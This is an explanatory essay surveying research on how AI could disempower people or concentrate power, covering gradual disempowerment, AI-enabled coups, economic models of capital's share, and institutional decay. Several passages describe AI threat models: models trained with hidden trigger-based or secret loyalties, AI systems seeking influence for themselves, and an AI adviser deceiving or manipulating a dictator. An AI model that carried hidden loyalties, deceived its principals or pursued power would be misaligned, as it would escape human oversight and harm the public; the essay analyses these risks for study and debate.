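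Better performance reduces most of the dangers of unreliable AI, but it makes people's loss of influence worse. If a system loses orders or invents legal precedents, its owner has a reason to keep employing people, and every improvement weakens that reason. Improvement also makes AI better at pursuing rewards that were harmful to begin with. If a video platform earns money from hours watched, a more capable system will find more ways to keep viewers watching late into the night.

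Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described much of this earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out whom to support. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. People could correct such measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning and would also rely on trial and error.

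Christiano expected no clear moment of failure. People would be getting richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He called this "going out with a whimper", and thought it could end more suddenly if training also produced AI systems that sought influence for themselves. Both scenarios assume that developers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume this, which makes their claim bolder and harder to defend.

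### Whether people must lose when AI gains

AI could gain power without people losing it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power over others from the power to do things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power. But a researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do more, while the patients gain too. AI systems that pursued goals would mostly seek the power to do things. People would lose power only for some further reason, such as the AI taking land they needed or finding it useful to control them.

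Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- **Domination:** AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. For example, people might live well and govern themselves on Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and decided what to do with it.

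Bales analyses only AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions also help with the gradual route. Relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Domination is harder to apply, since the body with power over a citizen may be a government or company that uses AI, rather than the AI itself. The tax example is not quite disenfranchisement either. Bales counts even a dictator's whims as human influence, so humanity still has a say if a few ministers direct the state, even though most people have lost theirs.

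Bales also finds that domination is most likely within a limited range of AI capability. The AI must be strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from their labour or to lose from their resistance. Even then, trade may serve it better than force. Beyond that range, it has little reason to control anyone. Kulveit and colleagues, however, think that people are in most danger once nobody needs them. The two positions are compatible, because an AI with no use for people might not bother to control them but might also have no reason to leave them any land or energy.

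Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much protection people get from being needed. People and an AI that cares nothing for them divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of only 1/*s* to live as well as they did before AI. Let *θ* be the AI's productivity without human help, as a fraction of its productivity with it. If a share of 1/*s* is also enough to keep people working, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

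*θ* < 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 10, people need a tenth of the resources to keep their old standard of living. The AI gains from giving them that much only if it would be less than 90% as productive without them. Even then, an AI with enough bargaining power could leave people worse off than before. If the AI needs no help, people can keep that standard of living only if they can inflict losses on it greater than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources.

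The model makes the reasoning precise, but Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent rather than showing it. Mohseni also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing. In the model, the AI has goals of its own. If AI instead remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

### Whether faithful AI would protect people

Davidson thinks that AI faithful to its users would prevent most of this. Even if nobody earned a wage, humans would by default still own the machines. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which culture was worth producing. Above all, leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Davidson reckons that a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and that so small a group could reach an agreement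 once they saw they were about to lose control. On this account, some people would become extremely powerful and the rest might lose out. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The argument about ownership is a strong reply to the claim that AI would take all the money, but it applies less to people who own little. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone capital and let them spend only the returns, so they would not depend on a new payment every year. Kulveit replies in the comments that property itself depends on the state to enforce it. People who lost their capital in an automated economy could not go back to work, as people who lose their savings today usually can.

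Kulveit also doubts that people with formal authority would keep real influence. British tax officials, for example, still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much they collect or how it is spent. One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded. The objection has some force, because Charles's resistance suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back, which is roughly what Davidson expects of presidents and chief executives.

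Competition is a better reply, because faithful advice to each person can still produce a result that nobody wants. If every employer in a town had a perfectly loyal AI adviser, each adviser would recommend replacing the staff, since the firm would save their wages and bear only a small part of the fall in local spending. If every firm followed the advice, they might all lose customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who make this argument about AI layoffs and propose a tax on automation to correct the problem. An adviser can explain the problem to its employer, but it cannot stop other firms from replacing their staff.

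In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit extends the point to a world in which every citizen has a loyal AI representative. Companies and governments would have representatives too, with far more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap AI model might have no such chance against the best one available. A company's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of citizens' representatives would have to agree on what their users want. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

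The history of earlier technology gives this view some support. *Agentic AI* (2026) examines ad blockers, spam filters, recommender systems and robo-advisors, all of which were promoted as acting for their users. It argues that users keep the power these tools offer only where they can collectively contest how the surrounding systems work. An ad blocker, for example, can do only what the browser allows.

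These replies are more convincing about ordinary citizens than about leaders, who are fewer and can pay for the best advice. Davidson describes a scenario in which leaders fail to protect themselves too. Companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and people come to believe that handing the future to AI is good. Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI takes over afterwards. Nobody knows whether they would. But if leaders do protect themselves and nobody protects the rest, most people will lose their influence to the few who own or command the AI.

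## The view that a few people will gain control

Some writers expect a few people to gain far more power than everyone else. They think AI systems will do what they are told, and whoever commands them will no longer need other people. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, does not require anyone to gain such power.

Until now, rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and their leaders declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not release money, and a general strike cut off transport and electricity. Kapp had soldiers but could not govern without the cooperation of officials and workers, and he gave up after four days.

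Owners depend on other people too. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Employers on that scale have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an obedient AI workforce.

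Refusal does not always protect the public. In 1920 most of the army's senior commanders declined to fire on the rebels, which left the elected government undefended. Machines that reliably upheld the constitution might have stopped Kapp on the first day. So a great deal depends on whether AI systems obey the law or a particular person.

### How a small group could seize a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the political version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has usually needed many conspirators and many more people willing to go along with them, but with enough capable AI, a handful of people might need neither. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws largely on that report and describes three groups who might try to seize power. The table lists what each group would need and which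 of the proposed safeguards apply most directly.

| Who might try | What they would need | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of an AI company | AI in government and the army that is secretly loyal to them, or sole access to far better AI than anyone else has | Monitoring of AI use inside the company; inspections for hidden loyalties; access for several independent bodies |
| Military commanders or a foreign government | Control of enough military AI, through the chain of command or by hacking | Several independent authorisations for extreme actions; a rule against attacking civilians; stronger security |
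| Heads of government, elected or not | AI that puts their orders above the law, and close surveillance of opponents | AI trained to follow the law; published rules on how it should behave; limits in contracts between companies and governments |

Secret loyalty is the least familiar item. A company's leaders would train a model to behave normally but favour their interests whenever it could do so unnoticed. If that model then helped to build its successors, the loyalty might pass to them and, some years later, to software that an army had bought without knowing about it. Outsiders with weaker AI might find it very hard to detect. As evidence, 80,000 Hours cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers trained models to turn hostile when a hidden trigger appeared, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Responding to such a trigger is much simpler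 than recognising a good moment for a coup and staying hidden during a determined search.

Plotters might not need to control the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces to stay out of the way. But mature democracies almost never have coups, and a group that seized one government would still face all the others.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased systems, describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the next model. The executive would still have to turn that advantage into control of the police, the courts and the army. A head of government already commands the police and the army, and only needs people to stop refusing orders. The third row of the table therefore looks the most plausible, though it has attracted less speculation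 than the first.

A takeover by a few people is also the hardest risk in the table to guard against, since someone with enough authority can remove a safeguard that gets in the way. Measures to prevent it can also conflict. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes a takeover by executives harder but a takeover by officials easier. Giving more organisations access to the best AI reduces any one group's advantage, but it also spreads dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Hadshar, who knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem, says that nobody yet knows which measures work. Hadshar's profile and the 80,000 Hours summary each share an author or a source with *AI-Enabled Coups*, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

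### Owners who no longer need workers

The economic version of this view doesn't require anyone to plot to take control. Rudolf Laine argued in an essay on capital that AI able to replace workers would weaken society's incentives to care about people and make existing powers "more effective and entrenched" (quoted in Drago's post *The Intelligence Curse*). Drago and Laine (2025) then expanded the idea into a series of essays under the same title.

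Laine observes that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, began two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Gifted people are rare and hard for outsiders to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. But a gifted AI system could be copied for anyone able to pay for the computing. The rich could then buy results directly, and talented newcomers without money would lose their main way of overtaking them.

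Drago and Laine expect the change inside companies to begin with fewer jobs for graduates. Firms would stop hiring juniors, later dismiss the ones they had, and then work upwards until only the top executives remained, directing a large AI workforce. Each stage would leave fewer people able to object to a decision.

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog helps separate these two reasons. The countries earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Neither ruler needed taxes from workers. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality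 in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can do quite well under a ruler who doesn't need their labour, provided they can still cause trouble. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to take away that protection too.

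### Why capital's share of income could approach one

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future. The difference is how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) can replace labour.

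Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Trammell makes the argument in words, but a standard production function shows how it works. Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Set both to 1 today, and let capital earn a third of all income. With an elasticity of 2, output is

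*Y* = (⅓√*K* + ⅔√*L*)².

If competition pays capital and labour what an extra unit of each adds to output, capital's share of income is

√*K* / (√*K* + 2√*L*).

If capital accumulates while the number of workers stays the same, capital's share rises toward 100%. It is 10/12, or 83%, when *K* reaches 100, and 98% when *K* reaches 10,000. Each machine earns less than before, but never less than a third of what it earned at the start, so owners may still find it worthwhile to build more.

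With an elasticity of ½, machines are of little use without people to work them. Output is 1 / (1/(3*K*) + 2/(3*L*)), and capital's share is *L* / (*L* + 2*K*). A hundredfold increase in capital would cut that share from a third to about 0.5%, but owners would stop building machines long before then, because an extra one would earn almost nothing. In general, accumulation raises capital's share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

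Wages rise in both cases. When *K* reaches 100, they are four times their starting level with an elasticity of 2, but only about 2.2 times with an elasticity of ½. Workers are therefore better paid in the economy with the higher elasticity, even though capital takes 83% of income there and its owners' income has grown fortyfold. This simple model shows that workers can lose most of their share of income while getting richer, but it leaves out shortages of land and energy, which could push wages down.

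When a large share of income goes to capital, income becomes concentrated only if few people own the capital. Trammell reports that the richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public shares owned by households. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing firms often stay private, so only founders, early employees and large investors share in their growth. Small differences in returns also compound. After 50 years, a fortune growing at 8% a year will have multiplied about two and a half times as much as one growing at 6%.

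Today someone who starts with nothing can catch up by working, and a poor country can catch up by importing machines for its workers to use. Full automation would make both impossible, and a family that spent its inheritance could not earn it back.

### What economists dispute

The argument assumes that machines can produce a close substitute for every good or service, and that those machines are plentiful. It also assumes that owners keep saving, that states protect their property, and that nobody redistributes much of it.

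However, Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the US economy. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, likewise puts most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two well below 1. Rognlie (2016) objected that accounts like Piketty's require improbably high elasticities, and found that scarce, expensive housing better explained the recent rise in capital's share of income.

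Trammell accepts this evidence about the past. The estimates come from economies in which most machines needed operators, so they are weak evidence about machines that do not. But by the same reasoning, past data cannot show that the elasticity will rise above 1. The case for that depends on forecasts of what AI and robots will be able to do.

People might also remain essential to some important kind of work. As everything else became cheaper, spending would shift towards that work, and labour's share of income could even rise. Trammell replies that labour's share could fall even if machines did not do every job. It is enough that customers accept a machine-made alternative instead of spending more and more on the human version. Parents who insisted on human teachers would keep up demand for teachers, but a few such preferences would not support a whole workforce. How common they will be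 depends partly on people's tastes, and not only on what machines can do.

A third dispute concerns redistribution. Trammell thinks that, as long as democracy lasts, voters may find it easier to tax an automated economy, because they would no longer need to reward hard work and because inherited wealth seems less deserved. But investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its taxes, puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, the investor would need about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other. At a 100% return, which full automation might make possible, it would take less than a year. Countries would therefore need to agree on a tax, and a country that refused might grow too rich for the others to punish.

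Even if the argument is right, the companies that build AI may not be the winners. Trammell notes that the railways mainly enriched the people who traded the goods that trains carried. Beren Millidge doubts that human owners would keep the capital at all.

### Whether the technology has to work

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) expect power to concentrate even if AI never replaces most workers. They wrote *Artificial Power* for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that takes no money from corporate donors. They argue that AI gives the organisations that use it more power over the people they use it on, "whether or not the technology even works well". Those people often do not know that a system was used to judge them, and they can seldom opt out or obtain a remedy. Robodebt is an example, because it worked badly and still left the burden of proof on recipients.

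*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's report, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can profit from AI however it develops, because AI developers rent computing from them. If computing stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, they can provide more AI at a lower cost through the search engines and office software they already own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

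Both outcomes depend on customers continuing to buy. If demand collapsed, the cloud companies would be left with very expensive data centres. AI Now said in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon, and called the boom a bubble. *The Data Center Storm* (Finn, 2026), a presentation for AI Now, still described the market as precarious. The 2025 judgment on demand now looks wrong, because Anthropic's revenue has since grown very fast, although its costs are also high. This growth makes it harder to believe that the industry's power is mostly hype, but it is not evidence that the power is widely shared.

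AI Now's advice to workers would also differ from Drago and Laine's. The institute sees organised labour as the clearest protection, which makes sense if AI often fails and employers still need their staff. If Drago and Laine are right, strikes will work only for a while, so workers should use them to win lasting political rights while they can. Drago and Laine also want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and defences against AI disasters that do not require a government to centralise control.

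### Whether rivals would stop one another

Presidents, generals and billionaires all risk losing power if one of them takes full control. Hadshar counts this as one of the best reasons for hope, and expects powerful people to fight hard to keep their positions. Rival companies and states are also developing AI, so a would-be ruler might never get far enough ahead to take control.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replies that a small lead can widen if growth accelerates, even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose a country's output is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of years it has left before the acceleration ends, and one country is a year ahead of another. When the follower has ten years left, the leader has nine and produces 11% more. The leader produces twice as much as the follower when the follower has two years left, and eleven times as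 much when it has 1.1 years left. If growth were steady at 3% a year, a country with a one-year lead would always produce 3% more.

Once the leader's growth slowed, a follower on the same path would catch up. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance by claiming resources that nobody else could yet reach. The reply also depends on AI substantially speeding up its own development, and Hadshar acknowledges that this effect may be weak.

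Rivals also have to notice the danger, but an AI company can keep its best systems secret, and its rivals may depend on advice from AI that the company built. If they do notice, they may try to seize power first.

Even a stable balance among rivals might do little for everyone else. Competing elites have often courted the public because they needed soldiers, taxes or votes. But five companies that relied on AI for their work could hold power as an oligarchy, keeping one another in check for decades without offering ordinary people anything.

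### Whether wealth buys political control

Wealth does not automatically give people political control, because a government can tax a company, break it up or take it over. A democracy can also survive a windfall for the state, as Norway and others have. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

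Hadshar agrees that having the best AI does not put anyone in charge of a government, but describes how it might lead to control indirectly. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would hesitate to offend them. Those companies could lobby each legislator individually, with tailored arguments and offers of AI help for the next campaign. In one invented scenario, a president wants to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. A government council whose systems run on one company's AI warns of economic collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest, but those advisers mostly come from the same two companies. The scenario depends on nobody having a good independent source of advice, so Hadshar wants legislatures and auditors to have access to the best systems.

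Trammell gives another reason ordinary people could keep some power. People have influence if an economy needs them, but also if they can wreck it. AI may spread the means of destruction widely, for example by making viruses easier to engineer, and governments might then have to keep the public reasonably content. A commenter objected that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that such a state would have good reason to keep a dangerous population small or closely watched.

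The critic's reply rests on the assumption that machines already do the state's policing. While people still do this work, a government can enforce a judgment against even the richest company, and its officers can refuse to enforce an unlawful order. The economic version of the argument therefore depends heavily on the political one, because the very rich would be much harder to challenge once the police and the army consisted largely of AI systems that obeyed them.

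## The view that those who hold power now could lose it

Several writers think that people who hold power now could lose it because of AI, even though obedient AI would be most useful to those people. A dictator might come to depend on an AI adviser, and newer fortunes might outgrow those of existing investors. Graduates who lose their careers might organise against the government. Courts and universities might lose public trust, or receive more work than they can handle. These arguments rest on different evidence, and any one of them could be right without the others.

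### Rulers who rely on an AI adviser

Autocrats usually lose power to people who work for them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, makes the same point about Rome, where generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of emperors, but no democratic revolution ever toppled one. Harari concludes that a dictator who uses AI to govern is relying on something more capable than any general and harder to control.

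The danger would grow with each task the ruler handed over. A hypothetical president might use an AI system to read intercepted messages, then to rank officials by loyalty, and finally to recommend whom to arrest. After some years the president would know the ministers mainly through the system's reports, which would give the system great influence in practice without any formal authority. If the system described a loyal defence minister as a plotter, the minister would probably be in prison before anyone could correct the mistake, and colleagues who doubted the report would be afraid to say so.

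Harari thinks that an AI could take power much more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". An AI that had won over an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. If an AI had a 50% chance of deceiving any one office-holder, it would capture a one-man regime half the time, but it would deceive all of five people who judged independently only about 3% of the time. Much of that protection disappears if all five take advice from the same AI system.

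Harari describes AI as an agent that makes its own decisions. AI systems have sometimes disobeyed their users in tests, but the argument would also apply to a system with no aims of its own, because somebody has to maintain it. An engineer or a foreign supplier who could quietly alter the reports would have the same power over the president as the commander of an emperor's guard had over the emperor.

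However, AI can also help dictators keep power. Communist Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not watch everyone. With cameras, phones and AI, a government could watch everyone using far fewer people. Harari gives the example of Iran, where facial recognition identifies women who drive without a hijab and the authorities may confiscate their cars. In an earlier essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. Soviet planners made bad decisions partly because they could not process all the information that reached Moscow, and AI might be able to process it.

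Surveillance also protects a ruler from the insiders who have removed most autocrats. Suppose a dictator has a 6% chance of losing power in any year, and two thirds of this risk comes from insiders. If AI surveillance halved the threat from insiders, the yearly risk would fall to 4%. AI manipulation would have to add more than two percentage points to that to leave the dictator worse off. Harari has identified a new danger for dictators, but nobody knows the real figures, so he has not shown that AI is bad for them on balance.

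Harari replies that centralised regimes cannot correct their own mistakes. An AI that runs an economy from one place will sooner or later make a terrible error, and a country without independent courts or a free press has no good way to discover it. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that regimes still need people to act on what surveillance finds. A camera can identify a protester, but someone has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey.

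If a ruler replaced the police with machines, as the writers who fear AI-enabled coups expect, one compromised system could bring the ruler down. Dictators have often kept rival security services to watch one another, and they might do the same with AI systems from different suppliers, but that would help only if the systems did not share flaws. Even if Harari is right, the public might gain very little, just as the Romans still had an emperor after a general replaced the previous one.

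### Owners whose capital loses its importance

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the argument that the rich will keep control because whoever owns the machines will collect the income. Millidge's counterexample is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without any violence. Millidge argues that humanity as a whole would be in the aristocrats' position if independent AI systems did most of the work.

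He gives five reasons, the first of which is that capital changes form. It used to be mostly farmland, but after industrialisation the best returns came from factories, railways and mines. Landowners who wanted those returns had to exchange land, which they understood, for assets they did not. An investor who now owns offices, patents and shares in carmakers may face the same choice if the best returns start to come from computing power or AI systems.

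Millidge doubts that anyone can buy a little of everything to get around this. An index fund holds companies that are already listed, while most growth in an economic upheaval comes from new ones. The best new firms may also need little outside money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and paid for the next out of its profits, so outsiders could not buy a large stake.

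Owners would also find it hard to charge as much as their capital is worth to the businesses renting it. Suppose that an owner rents identical data centres to three AI-run businesses, which could earn 100, 120 and 200 million dollars a year from them. The owner does not know which business is which, so it has to set a single price. It earns the most by charging 100 million, which brings in 300 million in total. The businesses keep the other 120 million and can use it to buy their own capital. According to Millidge, medieval landlords lost far less this way because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, so the rent could take nearly all of the surplus.

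His fourth reason is that even small losses add up. If the original owners keep 99% of all value in each round of investment and newcomers take the rest, the owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the owners' share would also decline faster in an economy transformed by AI.

This calculation puts the owners' entire stock of wealth at risk in every round. If a round lasts a year, the owners lose most of their share within a century, but if it lasts a human generation, the same loss takes over two thousand years. A milder assumption is that newcomers take a share *k* of only the owners' new gains. The owners' wealth then grows (1 − *k*) times as fast as the economy's total wealth. If the total grows *G*-fold, theirs grows *G*¹⁻ᵏ-fold and their share falls to *G*⁻ᵏ. The table shows the result when total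 wealth grows a thousandfold and the owners start with all of it.

| Share of gains that newcomers take | Owners' final share of all wealth | Growth in the owners' own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 32-fold |

On this assumption, a 1% leak hardly matters, and the owners lose control only if the leak is large. Millidge believes it is large, because he estimates that incumbents probably receive less than half of the value created today. He offers no data for this estimate, though much depends on it.

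Finally, shareholders own a company but usually don't run it. Managers know far more about a firm than its shareholders do, and someone with a small stake in 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. Shareholders can sometimes stop a disaster but seldom direct the business. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and better at coordinating with one another. Owners could therefore lose effective influence long before they lost their shares.

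The history is more mixed than Millidge's summary. British landowners were still among the richest people in the country in the late nineteenth century, and those with coal under their land or a growing city nearby often did very well. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns some of London's most expensive streets. Many others declined after the 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Wider voting rights and heavier inheritance taxes weakened them further. The fall in rents supports Millidge's point about being tied to an old form of capital, but the taxes suggest that aristocrats lost their wealth partly because they had lost political control.

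The analogy is weakest in comparing AI systems to industrialists, who were people with ambitions of their own and could own property. AI systems cannot legally own anything at present. If they go on acting for human users, the leaked value will go to other people, such as the founders of new firms. Some rich families would then replace others, as has often happened, and humanity as a whole would lose nothing. Millidge accepts that firms have little economic reason to build AI systems with independent long-term aims, but he thinks such systems could appear by mistake, through malice, or because businesses gradually give AI more autonomy. He wants people to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading or supporting themselves financially.

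Governments could also return some of the wealth to its original owners. Suppose that newcomers gain 1% of the owners' wealth in each round, while a tax returns 1% of the newcomers' wealth to the owners. The two flows are equal when each side holds half, so the owners' share stops falling at 50%. With a tax of 0.25%, it stops at 20%. Such a tax requires a government that people still control. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, at least on Earth, and thinks welfare states will probably pass much of the new wealth on to people.

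He also concedes that the result might be only relative disempowerment, with nearly everyone living much better than today. Humanity's shrinking share of the economy would not limit people's access to food, medicine or entertainment, but it would limit their access to anything in fixed supply, such as land. In the bottom row of the table the original owners are 32 times richer, but if everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price has risen a thousandfold and those owners can afford only 3% of it. They would also have little say over what the economy was for, which would be a serious loss to anyone who cares what happens in later centuries, though not to someone who just wants a comfortable life.

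### Graduates who turn against the government

Technology has displaced many workers without endangering governments. Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study the causes of political crises, gives horses as an extreme example. Engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, with no effect on politics because horses have no social power. American men without college degrees have some power, and as their wages stagnated and their unions weakened, they voted for populists such as Donald Trump but did not overthrow the government.

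Turchin's explanation is that discontented people need leaders. In his account, revolutions depend on counter-elites, educated and well-connected people who are shut out of the positions they expected. A society produces them when it trains more people for high positions than it has positions to fill. He argues that a surplus of highly educated young people was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. He expects AI to be more destabilising than earlier machines, which mostly replaced manual workers, because it threatens people with advanced degrees.

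Turchin worries most about young American lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Lawyers' reported starting salaries fall into two groups, with about a quarter near $190,000, about half near $60,000 and almost none in between. Many lawyers in the lower group owe $160,000 or more for their studies. When he wrote in 2023, Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He predicted that AI would deliver a "huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade, and said that societies in this position had usually ended in revolution, civil war or both.

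Readers of Turchin's blog raised two good objections, that the United States no longer has an unusually large number of young people and that it has no popular story about the better society a revolution would bring. Turchin agreed about age, since the number of people in the most volatile age group peaked in the late 2010s, but said that age was only one cause of instability and not the most important. The objection about ideas is harder to answer. The sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose work Turchin uses to link surplus graduates with revolution, later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology. He thought that without a shared story of injustice and change, people in distress grumble or despair separately.

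Turchin's list of revolutionary lawyers, which includes Robespierre, Lenin, Castro, Lincoln and Gandhi, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lawyers are common in ordinary politics too, so they would appear on both sides of most conflicts. Lincoln, for example, was the president the American South rebelled against. To show that a surplus of lawyers causes revolutions, one would have to compare societies that had a surplus with similar societies that did not.

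Early employment figures do not show the predicted collapse. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93% of American law graduates of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. But large firms often recruit well before graduation, so many of these offers were made when lawyers had barely begun to use AI. Recent American graduates as a whole were more likely to be unemployed than the average worker in 2025, but this gap opened before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot be its only cause. Turchin's forecast runs until about 2033, and it also depends on the losers organising, which employment figures cannot measure.

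One reader suggested that law firms may respond to AI by employing fewer assistants rather than fewer lawyers. Even if AI can do 44% of legal work, as estimated, the share of lawyers who lose their jobs could be smaller, because cheaper legal advice might bring in clients who could not afford it before. Turchin mentions that governments could create jobs and divide wealth more fairly, and points out that the United States managed large peaceful reforms in the Progressive and New Deal eras. Those reforms preserved the existing order by making it more generous. If reform fails and Turchin is right, the new rulers may be no kinder than the old ones, as his examples of Robespierre and Lenin suggest.

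### Institutions that weaken as they adopt AI

Courts, universities and newspapers have power because people accept what they decide or publish. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI removes people's reasons for doing so. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education. Hospitals and schools are the organisations that put those norms into practice. A hospital could therefore go on treating patients, with the same building and budget, after medicine as an institution had begun to decay.

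They describe three kinds of damage, the first of which is the loss of expertise. Institutions pass on knowledge when one employee learns from another, and that stops if AI does the junior employee's work. Better AI doesn't solve the problem, because staff lose skills and standing even when the system is right. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the error, which takes time the institution needed for other work.

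AI also cuts decision-making short. Suppose an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay. A patient learns that the insurer has refused a bill but not whether it had a good reason, and the staff may not know either. The software applies a rule that nobody can discuss, so nobody can propose a better one. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 and explains only that its AI system found the debt and is assumed to be accurate. Even if the sum were correct, the taxpayer would have little reason to think the demand lawful rather than arbitrary.

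Staff who use their own judgment can also refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that American missiles were on their way and did not pass it on. The warning turned out to be a system error. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions need people who will take such risks, and that an AI system, which has nothing to lose, cannot replace them.

The third kind of damage is isolation. People who ask a machine instead of a colleague get less practice at disagreeing and fewer chances to build trust. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-written material that creates extra work for whoever receives it. After receiving some, 54% of respondents saw the sender as less creative, 50% as less capable and 42% as less trustworthy. These are reactions to bad AI-written work, so they don't show that good AI-written work would harm relations between colleagues.

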